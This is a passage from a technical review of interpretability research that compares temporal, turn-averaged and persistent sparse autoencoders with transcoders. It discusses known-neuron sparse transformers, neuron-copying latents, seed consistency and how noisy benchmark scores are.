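$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|_2^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|_2^2\Big)$$

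The first loss reconstructs a chunk's own average, and the second predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. A third loss combines both and makes half of the latents available for predicting the neighbour. Predictive Concept Decoders also use later text as a target, but they predict it word by word with a second language model.

On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, 34.8% of randomly chosen latents from the first loss represented a stable concept that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE. When Wang and colleagues removed the usual verbal cues, these latents still detected 66% of backtracking cases, while both token-level SAEs, one of them a Temporal SAE, detected less than 5%. Given a passage, latents from the second loss were best at finding another from the same document that shared few words with it. The right passage was among the top five in 77.0% of cases,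 compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. This retrieval task closely resembles the second loss, so the backtracking result is stronger evidence that averaging helps.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average activations over one turn of a conversation instead. A latent that is 5 at one token out of 100 contributes only 0.05 to the average, while one that is 0.5 at every token contributes 0.5. Averaging therefore removes most word-specific detail before the activations reach the SAE. They trained on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct processing recorded conversations between people and chatbots. In one conversation, the chatbot wrongly claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to such puzzles, whereas a token-level SAE only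 had active latents for digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand to illustrate the difference.

A turn-averaged SAE can't describe single tokens. Its squared error on them was 1.8 times their average squared length, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. A nested version trains one group of latents to reconstruct the turn's average and all latents together to reconstruct each token. Its error on tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for a token-level SAE, and its error on averages was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for a purely turn-averaged SAE.

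### Smooth models or smooth methods?

A loss that rewards smooth latents will tend to produce them, so smoothness by itself is weak evidence about the model. This objection is less serious for a Temporal SAE, because its encoder receives only the current activation. The encoder has no memory, so a latent can stay active over a passage only if each activation in the passage contains something for it to detect. The loss only selects among information already in the activations. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, for instance, some latents from one text kept firing in the next. The loss encourages latents to respond broadly, but the activations must still have contained something that these latents detect.

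The objection is much stronger against the states of a Persistent SAE, because the update rule makes them smooth. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the states with the sparse activations behind them. On Gemma, the slow latents' states had a smoothness score of 0.03, but their activations scored 0.26, which is rougher than a standard SAE's. In one text spliced from four subjects, tokens were more similar on average within a subject than between subjects. The difference was 0.57 for the states but only 0.03 for the activations, so nearly all of the subject tracking in this example came from the update rule's averaging.

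Averaging also helps any classifier when the label stays the same for many tokens. Luo and colleagues report that adding a moving average to an already trained SAE works less well than training the two together. But in the subject and injection tests, they compared averaged states with the unaveraged codes of other SAEs. A moving average of the raw activations would have been a fairer baseline.

Luo and colleagues also found evidence of persistence without using any of these losses. They trained standard BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and measured how strongly the activation still pointed along a latent's decoder direction $\tau$ tokens after the latent fired. This signal faded roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in real documents, but as about $\tau^{-0.9}$ in texts made of sentences from different documents. At these rates, about 26% of the signal at $\tau = 1$ would remain at $\tau = 64$ in real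 documents, compared with 2% in the mixed texts. The signal also lasted longer for Persistent SAE latents with a higher $\lambda$, so the learned timescales reflect something in the activations.

However, the practical benefit for reconstruction is tiny. Adding the previous token's latents to a standard SAE's reconstruction removed less than 1% of its error, because the current activation already contains most of the useful context from earlier tokens.

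Even real persistence in the activations can come from the text rather than from information the model carries forward from earlier tokens. In the chunk-level experiments, Wang and colleagues run the model on the two chunks separately, so no information can pass between them. Latents can still predict one chunk from the other because both are about the same subject. A latent that stays active through an article on volcanoes may likewise be responding to new evidence of the topic in every sentence. Training these SAEs on a transformer with random weights, as Farnik and colleagues did for Jacobian sparsity, would help show how much of the smoothness requires a trained model.

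Some meaningful information also changes quickly. Der and colleagues observe that conceptual latents in token-level SAEs often fire at scattered positions. For example, a change of direction in a chain of reasoning may be important but brief. Training a Temporal SAE would do little to encourage the high-level latents to represent it, so people who look only at those latents could miss it.

### How a layer keeps information available

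These losses describe how activations change from token to token, not a step the transformer performs, because none of them compares a layer's input with its output. Suppose a latent for French stays active throughout a paragraph. Each French word may have activated it separately, or attention heads may have copied the information from the first sentence. The latent is equally smooth in both cases.

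Some of the methods also create links between tokens within a layer's activations that the transformer doesn't have. A Persistent SAE reconstructs the activation at one token partly from latents that fired at earlier tokens in the same layer, and the predicted code of Lubana and colleagues does something similar with attention. If researchers inserted these reconstructions into the model and traced a circuit through them, some of the circuit's links would come from the SAE, not the transformer. A Temporal SAE avoids this problem because it changes only the training loss and still encodes each token separately. Averaging over chunks or turns, however, discards which token contributed what.

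The steering results, the edited graph positions and the injection test show that later layers respond to some of the directions these methods find, but not how the information got there. One could test this by blocking attention to the earlier sentences in all layers up to the SAE and checking whether the French latent still fires. If a Temporal SAE's latent stopped firing, that would mean the model had been carrying the information forward. With a Persistent SAE, the test would have to use the sparse activations, because the state could stay high for several tokens after the model had lost the information.

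## Do the features show how a layer computes?

Most of the results so far concern how well latents predict an activation, a layer's output or the next token. Latents can predict these well even if the model uses nothing like them to compute its results. Editing the latents gives better evidence, but an edit can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. There are therefore three separate claims: that the latents predict a layer's output, that interventions on them have the predicted effect, and that the latents match the steps the layer takes.

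### What each claim needs

To support the claim about prediction, researchers have to show that the prediction beats a simple baseline, such as copying, on new text and barely changes the model's output when inserted. A transcoder can pass both tests and still contain shortcuts, like the latent Olah found for a single repeated data point.

The claim about interventions requires a prediction made before the edit, and an edit that changes nothing else. If researchers change a latent and replace the activation $x$ with the decoded result, they also throw away the SAE's reconstruction error, which can affect the output by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

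$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

Here $z$ is the original code and $z'$ is the edited one. If $z' = z$, the activation stays exactly the same. Further controls include edits of the same size in other directions, naturally occurring replacement values, and measurements of behaviour that the edit should not affect.

Even a well-controlled edit can mislead researchers about how a model computes its answer. Makelov and colleagues constructed an example of this, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose an activation has two components. The first is 1 in texts about cats and $-1$ in texts about dogs, but it doesn't affect later layers. The second would affect later layers if it were nonzero, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. Researchers take an activation from a cat text, $(1, 0)$, and change its component along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ to the value from a dog text, $(-1, 0)$. The component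 falls from $1/\sqrt{2}$ to $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which moves the activation to $(0, -1)$. The second component now affects later layers and can change the model's answer from cats to dogs. The direction $v$ therefore appears to carry the model's decision, although the model never uses this route on ordinary text.

Removing a latent may also change nothing even though the model normally uses it, if another pathway carries the same information. Evidence about the layer's steps must therefore also cover alternative pathways, or come from a model whose steps are already known.

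### Reading a latent's effects from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predict a latent's effects without running the model on any text. They combine its two vectors with the model's own weights:

- The encoder vector and the token embeddings show which input tokens activate the latent.
- The decoder direction and the unembedding matrix show which output tokens it makes more likely.
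- The decoder direction and the next layer's query and key matrices show how it could change where each head attends.

They then set the latent to zero on the text that activates it most and check the predicted effect.

Some latents have a clear list of output tokens, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "cold". On average, 24% of latents per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met Liu and Deng's criteria for such a list. These shares depend on cutoffs set at the median of one layer, so they don't estimate how many latents have a meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents in early layers mostly detected input tokens, and those in late layers mostly promoted output tokens.

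In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a latent with a clear list of tokens changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For other latents with decoder directions of about the same length, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. This difference is partly expected, because the residual stream carries the decoder direction to the unembedding unless later blocks cancel it. The attention results are more informative. Removing latents identified from the weights as important for a head's queries changed its attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing comparable latents. For keys, the ratio was 9 to 37.

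These experiments support the claim about interventions well, at least for direct effects. They don't show how the model produced the activation, because the SAE's weights don't describe the blocks before it. Applying the same method to SAEs with other training objectives could show whether a new loss changes what the latents do downstream.

### A transformer with known units

To test whether latents match a layer's steps, one would like a language model whose units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained such a model on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Its MLPs compute

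$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

Row $i$ of $V_{\text{in}}$ is the key of neuron $i$ and determines which inputs activate it. Column $i$ of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's value, the vector it adds to the stream. The main model has five layers, a 256-dimensional stream and 8,192 neurons per MLP, of which at most 8 are active for each token. Every MLP output is therefore a sum of at most 8 vectors from a known dictionary.

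The neurons also seem to be meaningful units. Automatic descriptions predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, against 61% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 67% for one with equally wide MLPs (guessing would give 50%). On 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95% of the probability that the full model gave the next token. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer's MLP and a transcoder on the same MLP. Both had 8,192 latents, the true number of neurons. For each neuron, they computed the highest cosine similarity between its value and any decoder direction, then averaged these similarities over all neurons. The table gives means over three seeds for several sparsity rules. "Error" is the share of the output's squared size that the SAE or transcoder fails to reproduce.

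| Sparsity rule | Recovery: SAE | Recovery: transcoder | Error: SAE | Error: transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.464 | 0.709 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 | 0.068 | 0.024 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.411 | 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 | 0.053 | 0.036 |

The transcoder did better in every row, and the recovery scores hardly differed between seeds. By comparison, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the transcoder recovers a typical neuron's value only roughly. Its encoder vectors matched the keys less well, scoring 0.564. Because keys and values are matched separately, the scores don't show whether the latent that matches a neuron's value also matches its key.

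### Why the transcoder does better

The result is surprising because the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, and the true values would be a perfect dictionary for it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reach low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the computation. A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's response to its inputs, so fewer such solutions are available to it.

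However, the errors in the table don't fit this explanation well. If the SAE had found a convenient alternative dictionary, its error should be low, but it is almost four times the transcoder's in the main setting. The SAE seems to have had trouble finding any good solution, even though the true values with the right codes would give zero error. Its encoder may be the reason.

Suppose three neurons have the value vectors $v_1 = (1,0,0)$, $v_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $v_3 = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3)$, and only the first two are active, each with strength 1. The MLP's output is then $(1,1,0)$. An encoder that scores each value vector by its dot product with this output gets 1, 1 and 1.33. If it keeps the two highest scores, it picks $v_3$ and drops either $v_1$ or $v_2$. Other encoder vectors could cancel the overlap here, but no linear encoder can cancel every overlap among 8,192 value vectors in 256 dimensions.

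The transcoder doesn't have this problem. Its encoder reads the MLP's input. The MLP picks its active neurons by applying one matrix and a TopK rule to that same input, so a transcoder with the same rule could copy the MLP's keys. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the matching rule can't explain the transcoder's advantage, because the advantage persisted with other sparsity rules. But all these transcoders have the MLP's basic form, in which a matrix scores the units, a rule selects a few, and another matrix adds up their vectors.

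The advantage may therefore come from the encoder's input as much as from the training target. The interpretability comparison by Paulo and colleagues has the same ambiguity. One could test this by fixing the SAE's decoder to the true values and training only its encoder. If the error stayed high, the encoder would be the cause. Whatever the reason, the transcoder recovered these neurons better than the SAE did.

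### From the sparse model to ordinary ones

The sparse model is close to an ideal case for both methods, since it has an exact dictionary and the main runs used the right number of latents and the right sparsity. The SAE's poor recovery is therefore a concern for ordinary models, while the transcoder's better score may not carry over to them. Nobody knows whether an ordinary MLP has such a dictionary, and its neurons may each take part in several features. The sparse model is also tiny. Its neurons respond to things like loud noises or the moral at the end of a story, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract reasoning and broad knowledge are beyond it.

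Another of their experiments is closer to an ordinary MLP. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, which left 7.8% of the output unexplained. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated on about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. SAEs and transcoders are supposed to undo this kind of superposition. Training both on the dense copy and checking whether they find the original sparse neurons would be a harder and more relevant test.

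### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

In ordinary models, researchers can at least compare transcoder latents with the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for 13 public transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models have gated MLPs, in which neuron $i$ has the value

$$a_i = \phi(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate},i} \cdot x, \quad u_i = w_{\text{up},i} \cdot x$$

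When $g_i$ is large, $\phi(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so $a_i$ is roughly $g_i u_i$. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are also about equal in size, the input direction that changes $a_i$ most is $w_{\text{up},i} + w_{\text{gate},i}$ when $a_i$ is positive and $w_{\text{up},i} - w_{\text{gate},i}$ when it is negative. Each neuron therefore counts as two units, one for each sign of $a_i$.

A latent counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder vector and decoder direction both have cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron. Random directions in Gemma 3 4B have an average similarity of about 0.02, so such matches are not due to chance. The table shows results for seven of the transcoders at a threshold of 0.7.

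| Model | Share of latents, second half of layers | Share of active latents, first half | Share of active latents, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but fire far more often than other latents. Across all 13 transcoders, they made up 14–59% of active latents in the second half of the model. At a threshold of 0.6, and counting only the layer two thirds of the way through the model, they made up 38–83%. Copied neurons therefore account for over half of the activity in many of these transcoders, but this result depends on the threshold and the layer.

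Neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. On Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the full transcoder's similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining latents alone reached about 0.05.

### What transcoders add to neurons

If the most faithful part of a transcoder consists of copied neurons, analysing the neurons directly may be simpler. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons for each token and corrected the result with a trained linear map. These reduced MLPs kept the model's output closer to the original than transcoders did, although their squared error was larger. The comparison gave the neurons an advantage, because the linear map was trained with a KL term and the transcoders had no such fine-tuning. Karvonen's results for SAEs suggest that a short KL fine-tune could have helped the transcoders too.

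Neurons also classified known concepts as well as or better than transcoder latents. On Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron reached an average score of 0.854, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.832 for the best transcoder latent. Transcoder latents did better on rare and specific patterns. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", the chosen latent's top example contained the phrase in 76% of cases, while this almost never happened for neurons. Similarly, three neurons with mixed meanings took part in translating the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder had latents specifically for red.

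Transcoders therefore seem most useful for separating concepts that neurons mix, but the latents that do this also have the least evidence of matching the MLP's steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend comparing any new dictionary with thresholded neurons and avoiding transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the MLP has neurons.

They also found that the training loss leaves much of the dictionary undetermined, so two transcoders can predict the MLP's output equally well with very different latents. In their TopK transcoders, the encoder vectors of non-neuron latents had a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values. When they started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the transcoder reached the same loss, but 92% of its encoder vectors had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after the random start.

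The other latents may still be right, since a good latent for a feature spread over many neurons shouldn't match any single neuron. The low Jacobian similarity is also ambiguous, given Olah's warning about artefacts of superposition.

An experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B shows that latents can matter even when removing them alone has no noticeable effect. Earlier work had traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, 87 latents write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing them all reduced accuracy from 94% to 31%. Removing only the 63 that closely resemble neurons reduced accuracy to 75%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. But those 24 must matter once the 63 are gone, because removing both groups reduced accuracy much further. This looks like a case of redundant pathways, where testing each group separately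 understates its contribution.

### Different seeds, different latents

If a model had one correct set of features and training reliably found it, two runs with different random seeds should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B. They found such differences in three language models and several kinds of SAE. The latents of TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than those of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

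Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They pair the decoder directions of two runs one to one, choosing the pairing $\sigma$ with the highest average similarity:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\sigma(i)}|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\sigma(i)}\|}$$

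TopK SAEs on language model activations reached an average similarity of about 0.80. This is consistent with the 30% figure, which counts only the latents above a similarity threshold. For example, if 30% of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.71, the average would be about 0.80. Only 30% of the latents would then count as shared at a threshold of 0.9, but all of them would at 0.7.

Song and colleagues also prove that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary under conditions that include near-zero reconstruction error and no two sparse codes giving the same activation. Like the identifiability theorem for eigenvalues, this result depends on conditions that real activations may not meet. For example, several SAEs described earlier left about a quarter of the variance in Gemma's activations unexplained.

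Their artificial data show why low consistency can be hard to interpret. An SAE with twice as many latents as there were true features recovered those features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other because the surplus latents differed from run to run. When the SAE had far too few latents, both similarities were low.

In ordinary transcoders, wider dictionaries added few stable latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted a latent as stable if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a latent in the other run. The number of stable latents rose from 9,800 in transcoders with 32,000 latents to only 22,000 in those with a million. For comparison, the MLP has 20,480 units, counting each neuron twice, once for each sign. In most of these transcoders,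 more than half of the stable latents were neuron features.

The claim that only copied neurons are stable doesn't hold for JumpReLU transcoders. With 262,000 latents, they had about 67,000 stable ones but only 13,000 neuron features. Most of their stable latents must therefore represent something other than single neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what that is.

Direct comparisons between training objectives are rare. At the same layer, with 262,000 latents and 64 of them active, 7.8% of a TopK transcoder's latents recurred in another run, compared with 4.8% for an SAE on the MLP's output. The transcoder was more stable, but both shares are low and come from only one layer of one model. Braun and colleagues found that pure end-to-end SAEs differed more between seeds than local or downstream-matched ones. Dhor and Chen's closure penalty also made dictionaries less alike. These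 studies measured similarity in different ways, so we can't use their results to rank the objectives.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Song and colleagues stress that a consistent dictionary can still give an unfaithful explanation. For example, Olah's shortcut latent may well appear with every seed because the training loss favours it, even though the network has no corresponding step.

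### What the benchmarks can distinguish

Benchmark scores are the most common evidence that one training objective gives better latents than another. Chanin measured the noise in SAEBench scores by running the tests five times on the same Gemma SAE with different random seeds. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, we can estimate that two single scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

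| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with five latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

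For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. A more basic problem is that, with 500 latents deleted, scores on both this measure and spurious correlation removal got worse as the SAEs trained. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal scores were negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality when the test deleted many latents.

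Random seeds in training add further noise. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and found that only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. The measures also ranked these SAEs almost independently of one another, though they agreed moderately on SAEs that were very different from each other.

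Some of the earlier comparisons are still credible. On Gemma, residualized SAEs improved probing by 0.054 with one latent and 0.036 with five, which exceeds the noise thresholds in the table. Skip transcoders beat SAEs in automated interpretability by 4 to 14 percentage points on the detection test, also well above the table's threshold of 1.6 points. But these thresholds come from a single SAE and don't include differences between training runs.

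None of these measures tests whether latents match the steps a layer takes, so a less noisy version of SAEBench wouldn't answer that question. Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 versions of the sparse transformers they trained, which could help answer it. Researchers could train end-to-end SAEs, Jacobian SAEs and transcoders with Jacobian matching on the same layer and compare how well each recovers the known neurons.
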